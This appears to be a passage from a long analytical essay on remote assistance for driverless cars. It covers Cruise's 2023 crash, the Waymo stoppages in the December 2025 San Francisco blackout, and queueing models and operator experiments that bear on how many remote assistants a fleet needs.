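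It is also uncertain exactly when the assistants connected. Dan Luu, a software engineer, transcribed the internal messages that the report reproduces as images. In one, Cruise's chief operating officer told colleagues that the car had moved one or two lengths before the assistants connected. Koopman says they connected while it was still moving. In both accounts, the car started moving before anyone could advise it.

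No remote assistant could have responded before the car moved again, because it stood still for only about 0.05 seconds. Data typically take three times as long to travel from a Waymo car to one of the company's American centres. By the time someone had watched and understood the video, the car would have been moving for several seconds.

This also helps clarify a passage in Quinn Emanuel's report, which states that Cruise's remote assistance had characterised the crash as a "minor collision". In Luu's transcription, the employee's notes read only "Detected as a minor collision, so design response is a permissible lane pullover", which does not attribute the detection to a person. Given the timing and Exponent's analysis, the classification must have been automatic.

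On the morning after the crash, an NHTSA official asked Cruise whether remote assistance and the car's sensors could each detect that the pedestrian was trapped. Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, said both could. For the sensors, this was true only in a limited sense. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. A person looking at that camera's view might have realized at once that she was trapped.

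Cruise made poor use of what its assistants had seen. At 3:45 am, more than six hours after the crash, Wood worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had probably moved with the woman underneath. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that anyone spoke to the assistants until the following week. To find out whether its triggers work, a company needs to question the people who receive the requests, especially when the car's software and its video conflict.

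### Asking without waiting

The crash doesn't quite fit the definition of a missed request, because the car did contact the remote centre but didn't wait for an answer. A developer has to decide both whether a car should call a person after a collision and whether it may move before that person replies. At Cruise, whether the car moved depended on how the software classified the collision, so when the software classified it wrongly, the car moved before a person could correct the error.

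Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least an override from the remote centre before moving again. With such a confirmation request, the car would have stayed still until someone approved the pullover. This would probably have worked, since the assistants had seen the pedestrian on the hood and could have checked the left-hand camera.

There is a reasonable case for pulling over without asking, because a car standing in a live lane can cause a second crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco had already complained about Cruise's cars getting in the way, and Cruise described the manoeuvre as a way to reduce risk and disruption after a collision. But the Cruise car had already stopped when it set off again in search of a better minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that such a condition does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. Moving was much more dangerous for the woman under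 the car than staying put would have been.

Suppose that a person ends up under the car in only 1 of every 1,000 apparently minor collisions with something other than a vehicle. If each car waited 30 seconds for an assistant to check, the 1,000 pauses would block a lane for a little over eight hours in total and prevent one person from being dragged. That seems clearly worthwhile on a street with a 25 mph limit. It is less clear on a freeway, where a stationary car could be hit from behind at high speed, so a sensible rule might depend on the road.

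A developer could also add a trigger for when the car loses track of a pedestrian. The Cruise car had tracked the woman for more than 35 seconds, until after the Nissan hit her, and then lost track of her just as it ran into something. Even if the software could not tell where she was, it had enough information to trigger a check. A rule that kept the car stopped after this combination of events would not have depended on the side of the impact or on the map.

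The issue remains with Waymo's cars, which also pull over after a collision without waiting for a person's confirmation. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey does not explain how the software determines whether someone is under the car.

### What the recall changed

On 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and his chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise then spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations to find out whether the same thing could happen again. Meanwhile, NHTSA began investigating whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians, citing two crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

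Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted on 2 November. A defect in the software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise said that a car with the updated software would have stayed still on 2 October. It had already installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to do the same in its driverless fleet before restarting service.

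In the recall, Cruise updated the collision detection system, but it does not mention any new requirement for a person to approve a pullover. As described, the software would still choose whether to move or stay still, and would be more likely to choose correctly in this kind of crash. The update therefore addressed a known error but gave less protection against errors Cruise had not yet found, for which a pause and a human check would have been more useful.

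Vogt had defended frequent requests partly because human review was useful, and in many ordinary scenes it may well have been. According to Quinn Emanuel, the 2 October crash was the first time in more than five million miles that a Cruise car had been involved in injuring a pedestrian. At one request every 2.5 to 5 miles, the cars would have made between one and two million requests over that distance, if the rate had been constant. Some of those requests may have prevented other crashes. But a car that requests help at every awkward junction can still move without permission after a collision if its software has classed the collision as minor. More sensitive triggers for ordinary driving would have produced more requests without changing what the car did on 2 October.

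## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025: too many requests at once

The Cruise car in 2023 moved off before a remote assistant could look at the scene. In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, by contrast, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic signals, asked a person to confirm that they could cross, and waited in the road because the answers were slow to arrive.

A fire at a PG&E substation had cut power to nearly a third of the city, or about 130,000 customers, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post from three days later, Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car could also send a confirmation request before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and says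 they worked in smaller outages.

### From noon to the suspension

Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account in a filing on 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state agency that permits robotaxi companies to charge for rides. Three weeks earlier, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company had refused to give the agency the number of stopped cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets.

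Half of the times below come from the filing. The mayor's messages and the 4 PM statement come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The time of the public announcement comes from Mission Local (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
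| 4 PM | Waymo tells the San Francisco Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
| About 5 PM | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 PM | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends rides and begins parking its cars or sending them back to depots |
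| Shortly after 7 PM | Waymo announces the suspension |
| 8:24 PM | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear |

The city's account of the afternoon differs from Waymo's. A San Francisco Standard article reprinted by Lightsource dates the first complaint about a Waymo stopped at a dark traffic signal to about 2:30 PM. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told a hearing on 2 March 2026 that trouble with the cars began "almost immediately". One early complaint doesn't disprove Waymo's account, but the company may have noticed the problem only when its queue of requests grew.

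Waymo's managers told the hearing that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic, and that they had wanted passengers to finish their trips. Meanwhile, according to SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, at least three stationary cars got in the way of emergency crews. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

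The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo blamed the hotline delays, too, on the surge in requests from its cars. When the city tried to report blocked roads, Waymo's support staff were already overwhelmed by requests from the cars blocking those roads.

### What 1,593 stoppages can tell us

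The CPUC counts a stoppage when a driverless car stands still for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Between noon and 11 PM, Waymo's cars had 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Only 829 cars entered the area, so they averaged nearly two stoppages each. Several reports mistakenly gave the number of stoppages as the number of stalled robotaxis, putting it at more than 1,500.

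More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two.

At two minutes each, the stoppages add up to at least 53 hours. The true total must be higher, but Waymo declined at the hearing to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, so it is unclear whether a typical stop lasted three minutes or thirty.

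Waymo argues that the count exaggerates its cars' effect on traffic, because it includes cars caught in congestion or waiting behind another stationary vehicle. This is fair, although Waymo's own cars caused some of the congestion. The count also leaves out every car that waited less than two minutes.

The 7,000 crossings are just as hard to interpret, because a car that waited ten minutes for approval before crossing would presumably count as a success. Without the number of requests, nobody outside Waymo can work out how often a dark signal caused one, or how many requests were false. The share of false requests was probably high, since the cars had crossed many dark signals that afternoon without trouble.

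### One cause, hundreds of doubtful cars

Waymo hasn't explained why its cars requested checks at some dark signals and crossed others without them. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, told the hearing that the cars requested more checks as they met more dark signals towards evening. Sunset was just before 5 PM, so unlit streets and headlight glare may also have lowered the cars' confidence. Traffic may have mattered too, since a passenger told Fortune that his car kept moving while it was in a quieter part of the city.

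Waymo's trigger suited a small fleet whose cars ran into difficulties at different times. Suppose 800 cars each spend 1% of their time waiting for an answer, for unrelated reasons. On average 8 are waiting, and the chance that more than 20 are waiting at any given moment is below 1 in 10,000, so a team that can serve 20 cars at once is almost always large enough. Then the power fails, and all 800 cars meet dark traffic signals. If a tenth of them are in doubt at the same moment, 80 cars need an answer, four times as many as the team can serve, and a queue forms.

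These requests are correlated, meaning one event causes many of them. With 20 cars in the city, a power cut could have left at most 20 waiting for help. The same trigger became more hazardous as the fleet grew, even though each car was no more likely to request help.

Under the cost rule described earlier, a car should have needed a stronger reason to ask for help at 5:30 PM than at noon because the queue had grown. Waymo does not describe any mechanism that raised the threshold as the queue grew.

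According to the filing, the cars wait at such junctions until an assistant has dealt with their request. In effect, the time-out was very long, or there was none. If the cars had crossed anyway after a short time-out, that would have defeated the purpose of the check. But a car could have stopped waiting after a minute and turned right, or pulled in to the kerb, if it had room.

The stopped cars also made the problem worse. A car waiting at a junction blocks the one behind it, which may then start its own timer and send its own request. Drivers stuck in a jam are less likely to take turns, which makes the junction harder for the next automated car to interpret.

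In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith notes that pictures from that evening show some robotaxis blocking others. He points out that someone may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote centre treat each car independently. Suppose three cars are stopped nose to tail and the rear car's request arrives first. Assistants who answer requests in order of arrival would start with a car that can't move until the two in front have gone.

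Smith wrote most of his analysis before Waymo had given its explanation, and he considered other causes. The wireless network might have failed, or the cars might have rejected the advice they received. He also suspected poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, a weakness he has seen elsewhere in the industry. Such systems could make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo's account best fits a backlog of requests but doesn't rule out poor sorting. Waymo told the hearing that it had since set up a form of triage for operational problems.

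### Telling the cars about the outage

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often the cars request help. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there more context and, according to the filing, reduces their requests about dark traffic signals. An internal alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Jain making a stronger claim, that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

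There is a good statistical case for this. When a car detects no lit lamp, either the signal is dead or the car has missed a working one. Which is more likely depends on how many nearby signals are dead. The table assumes that the software always recognises a dead signal and mistakes a working one for a dead one once in 10,000 times. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Signals that are dead | "Dead" readings that are wrong |
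|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 11 |
| Blackout | 9 in 10 | About 1 in 90,000 |
| Power mostly restored | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 |

On an ordinary day, a 1 in 11 chance of running a red light easily justifies a request. In a blackout, unlit lamps almost certainly mean the traffic light has lost power, and hundreds of cars would be sending people requests that could be avoided by telling every car about the outage. Giving cars this regional information is therefore better than simply relaxing the threshold, because it improves the estimate that triggers a request.

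The last row shows why Waymo has to keep the mark up to date. If Waymo leaves it in place after most of the power has returned, a car may trust a reading that is wrong about 1% of the time. That is above the 0.7% threshold from the earlier example, so the car should be asking for help again.

The mark must also be applied early enough. An alert based on a surge in requests would have gone off around 5 PM on 20 December, less than an hour before Waymo suspended the service. The signals had been failing since noon, so a mark based on news of the outage could have been in place hours before the queue formed. Waymo doesn't explain whether a person or a computer applies the mark, or on what evidence.

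A more serious risk is that the mark settles only one of the things a car might need to check. The remote assistants were supposed to verify that it was safe and appropriate to go through the junction, which also depends on what is happening there. According to Waymo's post, police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions. A car that treats one of these junctions as a four-way stop may go when an officer is telling it to wait.

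If the mark only stops cars from asking whether the signal is dead, other triggers could still prompt a request when a car mistakes the officer for a pedestrian. If it stops all requests at dark signals, as Jain's remark could imply, the car will cross without anyone looking. Waymo hasn't specified which of these the mark does. A sensible compromise would be for cars to keep asking wherever they detect somebody standing in the road, an emergency vehicle or cones, since few of the 7,000 crossings are likely to have involved them.

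Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, said Waymo needed a much larger workforce to draw on in emergencies. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings calls for federal rules to guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. Waymo's incident manager, Sam Cooper, said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no number. Jain said Waymo could already add assistants to meet demand.

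Extra staff could help with almost any surge in requests, whereas the blackout mark wouldn't help in an earthquake that filled the streets with rubble but left the lights on. But staff called in after a surge begins arrive late, and keeping them on duty all year is expensive. For power cuts, better information seems the right first step. Waymo would still need reserve staff for emergencies it hasn't thought of, and its public statements contain little evidence of how many it has.

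### The mass stoppages of 2026

The best-known mass stoppages of 2026 had other causes, so they don't show whether the blackout mark works.

On 31 March, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped across Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some cars standing in the middle lanes of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides. Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. China then suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles.

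EVMagz cites unnamed industry insiders who claim that the Wuhan cars stopped as a built-in safety response, but this is weak evidence. Each car in San Francisco worked normally and was waiting for permission, whereas the Wuhan cars seem to have shared a fault. If they were unable to move, more remote assistants would not have helped. A fleet that runs the same software and depends on the same servers can fail all at once even if its triggers are set perfectly.

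On 4 July, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic near San Francisco's Presidio after a fireworks display. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* notes that some ran out of power and needed towing, and that Waymo blamed congestion. The number that had asked for help is not public. The event shows that an electric car can't wait for help indefinitely, because its computers eventually drain the battery it needs to move.

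Waymo was more cautious before a storm on 18 November 2026. It reduced its Bay Area fleet beforehand and paused the service at about 11 AM, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several cars still stalled on flooded streets and held up traffic, Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Reducing the fleet limited how many cars could get stuck, without any change to the triggers. But Waymo could do this in advance only because the storm was forecast, and a substation fire happens without warning.

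Waymo's cars also made the opposite error that year. In May they drove into freeway construction zones, and the company took them off Bay Area freeways until it had updated the software, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026). It is unclear whether those cars asked anyone for help, but a developer that responds to December's jams by making its cars quicker to proceed everywhere would risk more mistakes of this kind.

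No regulator has publicly tested the remedy either. In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during operational disruptions, and in August they approved its expansion to more of California. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that San Diego's transit agency had cited the December outage in a protest, fearing that stopped cars would block its buses and trolleys. The staff ruled this outside the scope of their review, which covered Waymo's passenger safety plan. Another state agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles, oversees safe operation on the road.

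### When stopping is the hazard

A car that stops to wait for an answer is less likely to hit anything, but it can still cause harm. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes online videos of other vehicles running into stationary robotaxis, although police reported no injuries. In San Francisco, the ambulance and fire crews lost time, and NHTSA has since warned developers about vehicles that cannot interact safely with first responders.

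A car stopped in a live lane can meet J3016's definition of a minimal risk condition, and Smith wants that definition to include a minimum standard of safety. In his view, a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a proper minimal risk condition while it waits for help is a Level 4 vehicle. If it pauses in live traffic where a human driver wouldn't, Level 3 might be the more accurate label, because its safety would then depend on somebody answering.

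In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that stopping reduces risk only if the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle, and that at an emergency scene they often can't. Their examples include about ten robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, cars in Austin that pulled over in bad weather and partly blocked a ramp, and a car that was in an ambulance's way after a shooting in Austin in March 2026.

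Their evidence comes from news reports and public hearings and doesn't include a count of harmless stops, so it can't show how often stopping goes wrong. Their list also includes cars that drove through emergency scenes or away from police officers, and those cars would have done better to stop. The cases support the narrower conclusion that a car needs to understand the scene before it can tell whether stopping is safe, but a car usually stops to ask for help when it doesn't understand the scene.

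Tandon and colleagues propose cars that can follow gestures and spoken instructions from police and firefighters, along with more remote guidance. On 20 December, remote guidance had run out. A firefighter who could tell the car in front of the fire engine to back up would not have needed the hotline, but the car would have to distinguish a firefighter from someone pretending to be one.

Developers can also reduce the harm by choosing where a car waits. A car that stops in the middle of a junction blocks two streets, while one at the stop line blocks a single lane and one at the kerb may block nothing. A car approaching a dark signal could send its request from half a block away and pull in if no answer arrives before it reaches the junction. It would sometimes send requests it didn't need to, but waiting at the kerb would delay other road users very little.

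## From request rate to workload: staffing models and operator experiments

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars sent requests faster than its remote assistants could answer them. A company can cause the same problem on an ordinary day by choosing a trigger setting that creates more work than its staff can do.

The workload is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the handling time, which is how long an assistant spends on each request. If a fleet sends 300 requests an hour and each takes 2 minutes, that makes 600 minutes of work every hour, enough to keep 10 assistants busy without a break. With 12 on duty, their utilisation, or the share of their time spent on requests, is 10/12, or 83%. The waiting time is the time between a car sending its request and an assistant starting on it.

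Ten assistants could keep up only if requests arrived at perfectly even intervals. In practice requests arrive unevenly, and assistants can't use idle time to handle requests that haven't arrived yet. The table shows the average wait calculated with Erlang C, a standard queueing formula that assumes requests arrive independently and handling times vary widely.

| Assistants on duty | Utilisation | Average wait |
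|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 11 | 91% | 82 seconds |
| 12 | 83% | 27 seconds |
| 13 | 77% | 11 seconds |
| 14 | 71% | 5 seconds |

If engineers now make a trigger slightly more sensitive and requests rise by 10% to 330 an hour, the average wait with 12 assistants triples from 27 seconds to 83. A thirteenth assistant would bring it down to 28 seconds. A small change in a threshold can therefore have a large effect on the queue, depending on how busy the assistants already are.

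### An invented fleet of 800 cars

Erlang C assumes that requests come from an endless supply of cars. In a real fleet, a car waiting for an answer doesn't usually send another request, so the queue can't grow forever. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car drives for 3 minutes, sends a request, waits for one of 70 remote assistants to spend a minute answering it, and drives on.

If all 70 assistants are busy, they answer 70 requests a minute. The number of cars must equal this rate multiplied by the time a car takes to go through the whole cycle:

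800 = 70 × (3 + wait + 1)

The cycle therefore lasts 800/70, or 11.4 minutes, including a 7.4-minute wait. At any moment, 210 cars are driving, 70 are getting help and 520 are stopped in the queue.

The table shows the effect of making the triggers less sensitive. The last three rows also account for chance variation, using the same assumptions as Erlang C.

| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute if no car had to wait | Average wait |
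|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 200 | 7.4 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 133 | 5.4 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 89 | 2.4 minutes |
| 10.4 minutes | 70 | About 15 seconds |
| 12 minutes | 62 | About 1 second |
| 15 minutes | 50 | Almost none |

The threshold is 10.4 minutes between requests, when the cars send 70 requests a minute, the most the assistants can answer. A company whose cars drove for 12 minutes between requests would see hardly any queue, and might conclude that it could make its triggers more sensitive. If the interval then fell to 8 minutes, the average wait would rise from a second to more than two minutes.

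The same steepness helps a company that is only moderately overloaded. If its cars drive for 8 minutes between requests and engineers remove one request in four, for example by finding a signal that produces fewer false requests, the interval becomes 10.7 minutes and the wait drops below 15 seconds. Cutting the handling time from 60 seconds to 45 would have about the same effect, even if the cars asked just as often.

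The example leaves out the extra requests that stopped cars can cause by blocking others, so the real tipping point is probably at an interval longer than 10.4 minutes.

### Published staffing models

Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, used queueing formulas to estimate how many people American cities would need at the busiest time of day. They assumed that one in ten vehicles is driverless, that each has one disengagement per 11,000 miles, and that a remote person spends 10 minutes on each disengagement. In their basic model, a request that finds everybody busy is lost, which corresponds to a car going straight to its fallback. They allowed 1 request in 1,000 to be lost.

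| City area | Steady requests | Highly bursty requests | Average wait of 20 seconds for cars that have to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | 122 | 108 |
| San Francisco | 40 | 51 | 54 |
| Buffalo | 13 | 18 | 35 |

New York has 17 times Buffalo's traffic but needs only 8 times as many assistants. Chance variation in the number of busy assistants grows with the square root of the average. If an average of 100 are busy, the number typically varies over time by about 10, a tenth of the average, but if an average of 4 are busy, it varies by about 2, which is half. A small centre therefore needs a much larger reserve in proportion to its work. In the model, New York's assistants would be busy about three quarters of the time and Buffalo's about a third.

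The last column follows from a simple formula. To keep the average delay at a chosen target, counting only the cars that have to wait, a centre needs the average number of busy assistants plus the handling time divided by the target. With a handling time of 600 seconds and a target of 20 seconds, that means 30 extra people in every city, large or small. With a handling time of 30 seconds, it would mean one or two. A company whose assistants deal with most requests in seconds can therefore keep waits short with little spare staff.

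Hampshire and colleagues illustrate bursty requests with a fallen tree, where the first car to arrive requests help and the cars behind it soon do so for the same reason. In their highly bursty case, the variance of demand is four times the average. Demand would vary roughly that much if requests always arrived in groups of a fixed size, somewhere between four and seven depending on how much handling times vary. The 11 extra assistants in San Francisco could handle the requests caused by a fallen tree, but probably not those caused by a power cut that leaves 80 cars needing help at once.

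The paper's best-known result is that one remote person could replace about 14,840 human drivers. The queueing method is sound, but this result depends almost entirely on the assumption that a car needs help once every 11,000 miles. That was the lowest disengagement rate any company reported in California for 2018, and a disengagement is not the same as a request to a remote centre. Ten minutes of work every 11,000 miles comes to about 0.05 seconds per mile. Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time in 2023, which at 10 mph is 7 to 14 seconds per mile, or 130 to 260 times as much. At Cruise's rate, New York would need thousands of assistants instead of 103.

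Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, considered an unusual design in which a car that needs help asks many people at once. The car's software simulates several ways the next few seconds could go, different people respond to each one, and the car uses the response that fits what happens. Each disengagement therefore creates a batch of tasks. Using Cruise's 2018 rate of one disengagement per 5,205 miles, a minute per task and batches that averaged 100, 250 or 500 tasks, they calculated how many staff were needed to keep the chance that everyone is busy to 1 in 1,000.

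With a fleet of 1,000 taxis, even batches of 500 required no more than one person per car. But such a fleet would have only about two disengagements an hour, so on average about 16 people would be busy and nearly all the others would be waiting for the next batch. The design is extreme, but the mathematics applies to any event that produces many tasks together. A centre that must answer everyone at once has to staff for the largest likely batch, and the average workload is a poor guide to its size.

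Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, observes that driving vehicles remotely was common in the industry but had received little attention from researchers. A poster on this research, *Challenges for the Remote Operation of Vehicles* (2020), describes a model that estimates how many remote operators a large fleet needs. Remote driving should require more staff than remote assistance at the same request rate, because a remote driver stays occupied until the vehicle is past the problem, while an assistant may be free as soon as they answer the request.

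### How long an answer takes

Staffing models need a handling time, and laboratory studies give some idea of it. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml had 18 people respond to requests from a car in six filmed traffic situations. The participants saw the road on one screen and information about the car on another, and answered with a pen on a touchscreen. Each participant tried three methods: drawing a path around the obstacle, marking points for the car to follow, and labelling the obstacle as free to pass, static or dynamic.

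Labelling took an average of 28 seconds, drawing a path 34 and marking points 36, but the differences were not statistically significant. Choosing one of three labels takes a second or two, so participants probably spent most of their time working out what was happening. If so, simplifying the answer doesn't shorten a request much, provided the person still looks at the scene properly. The result also suggests that an assistant who approves a plan within a few seconds may not always have understood the scene.

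In the invented fleet, a handling time of 30 seconds would double the assistants' capacity and move the tipping point from 10.4 minutes between requests to 5.2. Professional assistants may be faster still, since participants in the study sped up with practice. But the participants' task was easier in that each new request arrived 3 to 8 seconds after they had finished the last one, never while they were still working.

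Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, tested 34 people with the technical qualifications that German law requires of a driverless vehicle's supervisor. The participants dealt with three simulated cases: an unclear object (a puddle reflecting the surrounding buildings), a blocked lane and a change of route. In some trials, they also did a memory task that stood in for other duties, such as helping a second vehicle. They had to compare each item in a sequence with the item one or two places earlier.

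The researchers measured how long participants took to accept a request and then to resolve it. They also asked about situation awareness, which means noticing what is in a scene, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Even with the memory task, participants kept sufficient situation awareness and resolved the cases quickly. That is encouraging, but remembering a sequence is not much like helping a second car, because an assistant with two cars has to keep two similar streets apart and could apply what they saw on one to the other.

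### Several cars at once

Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested this more directly by asking 23 people to guide one to four simulated cars through motorway roadworks within 120 seconds. All the requests arrived together. Participants chose one of the paths the car suggested, marked points on the road or drew a path with the mouse.

When participants had more simultaneous requests, they left more of them unfinished, and stopped cars spent more time without attention. Their workload ratings, on a 20-point scale, rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. They also guided the cars less accurately when they had more than one to look after, letting them stray further from the middle of their lanes.

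Participants who answered requests by drawing paths fell behind much faster as requests increased, while those who chose from suggested paths left the fewest cars unattended. Choosing took as few as three inputs for the whole 600-metre route, compared with seven for marking points and ten for drawing. This advantage depends on the car suggesting at least one good path. The simulated cars always did, but a car that asks for help because it has misread the road may not.

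Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be suitable, and report that participants were most satisfied with two. The second claim does not match their own figures. Lower scores on their scale mean greater satisfaction, and the average was −0.86 with one request and −0.47 with two, so participants were more satisfied with one.

Working on several requests in parallel is also not always quicker. If an assistant has four requests that each need 30 seconds of attention, answering them one after another releases the cars after 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds, an average of 75. Switching between them releases all four cars near the end of the two minutes, or later if each switch takes time. Switching makes sense when a car needs a series of instructions and drives for a while between them, as in the roadworks. For a single question about a row of cones, an assistant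 should usually finish with one car before starting on the next.

In *Human-Autonomy Teams*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) draw on research into control rooms in the nuclear, oil and shipping industries and argue that task switching depends heavily on the number of vehicles per operator. When requests arrive in a shared queue, though, the trigger settings matter as much as this ratio. An assistant covering 40 cars that each ask every two hours gets 20 requests an hour, a third as many as one covering 10 cars that each ask every ten minutes.

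These experiments are small and short. Most participants were in their twenties, those in ROADS had no experience of remote control, and each session lasted minutes instead of a working shift. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf and Diermeyer, 2025) lists only three earlier studies of complete screen designs for remote assistance, with between 13 and 34 participants. *What is worse than a back seat driver*, a review of research on remote operation, identifies poorer situation awareness, higher workload and less capacity to intervene in time as recurring problems. It argues that researchers should ask which remote tasks are appropriate for people, not only which are technically possible. The experiments can support the view that a person can handle a couple of requests at once, but not that they could do so throughout a shift.

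### What many false requests do to people

False requests lengthen the queue, and they may also change how assistants answer. In the earlier detector example, only 2% of requests concern a wrong plan. An assistant who handles one confirmation request a minute at that rate sees 480 in an eight-hour shift, of which about 10 need a correction. Someone who approved all 480 without looking would be right about 470 times.

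People who have had the same answer turn out right hundreds of times may well stop checking, which would raise the threshold calculated earlier. That threshold was 0.7%, made up of 0.5% for assistants' mistakes and 0.2% for the cost of asking. If assistants approve half of all plans without looking, only the other half of the requests can prevent a mistake, so the cost term doubles and the threshold rises to 0.9%. If they approve nine plans in ten without looking, it rises to 2.5%. A trigger that leads assistants to approve plans without looking therefore makes its requests less worthwhile.

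Psychologists have studied a related problem with alarms for decades. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described how people stop using a warning system that raises too many false alarms, and trust one too much when it seems reliable. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled the results of earlier experiments and estimated that a warning aid that is right less than about 70% of the time can be worse than no aid.

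The 70% figure doesn't apply to remote assistance. In the experiments behind it, people could do their task, such as watching a display for faults, without the aid. A poor aid distracted them from evidence they could see for themselves. Remote assistants who respond only to requests have no such evidence, so even a trigger that sends mostly unnecessary requests can help them, as long as they answer each one carefully.

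The loss of trust probably carries over, but it may look different. A pilot can ignore a warning light, whereas a car waiting for permission stays in the queue until somebody deals with it. An assistant who no longer believes the requests is therefore more likely to approve them quickly than to ignore them. Correa-Jullian and colleagues also expect the settings for alarms and intervention timers to affect how much operators trust a driving system, although they did not run an experiment.

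In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 participants monitored videos from three, five, seven or nine simulated driverless cars for 15 minutes at a time and decided when to call in another operator. When a car had stood still for 10 seconds, an amber border normally appeared around its video. The researchers sometimes left out this alert, expecting participants to miss more of the cars that needed help.

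Instead, participants intervened more often without the alert, both when the car needed help and when it didn't. Bogg and Birrell think the amber border reassured people that the car was aware of its situation. A simpler explanation is that participants had learned that amber meant a stop was probably temporary, so a car that stood still without the border turning amber may have looked faulty. Either way, an alert that usually accompanied harmless stops made people less likely to act on a harmful one. Alarm research would predict this neglect of rare problems, although these alerts were not requests for help.

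Participants also usually followed the cars' requests, intervening 92% of the time when a car asked for help and holding back 94% of the time when it didn't. These figures don't separate obedience from good judgement, since cars that asked for help often needed it. But they suggest that a person watching several cars would be a weak safeguard when a car fails to ask for help it needs, because people take the lack of a request to mean that no help is needed.

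A developer could test whether its assistants approve plans reflexively by occasionally showing them a recorded scene with a wrong plan, without connecting the answer to a real car. Airport security uses a similar test when it adds images of fake weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage. Asking assistants to label objects instead of approving plans may also help, because they can approve a plan without studying the picture but would find it harder to tell a parked van from a queue of traffic without looking. In the study by Nick and colleagues, participants also found labelling the least demanding of the three methods.

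### When requests are rare

As the software improves and false requests disappear, assistants may have too little to do. Schrank and colleagues note that low workload leads to boredom, and they cite a 2016 train accident at Bad Aibling in Germany as an example of the danger of distraction at work. A train controller was playing a game on his phone when two trains collided on a single track, killing twelve people.

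A large fleet can partly avoid this by reducing its staff as requests fall, so that the rest stay reasonably busy. Boredom is harder to prevent in a small centre, where chance variation requires a large reserve, as in the Buffalo figures. People on standby for emergencies get bored too. If 70 assistants are enough on an ordinary evening and another 70 are on duty in case the power fails, utilisation halves. The company could give the reserve other work that they can drop at once, such as reviewing driving logs for missed requests, which would also help improve the triggers.

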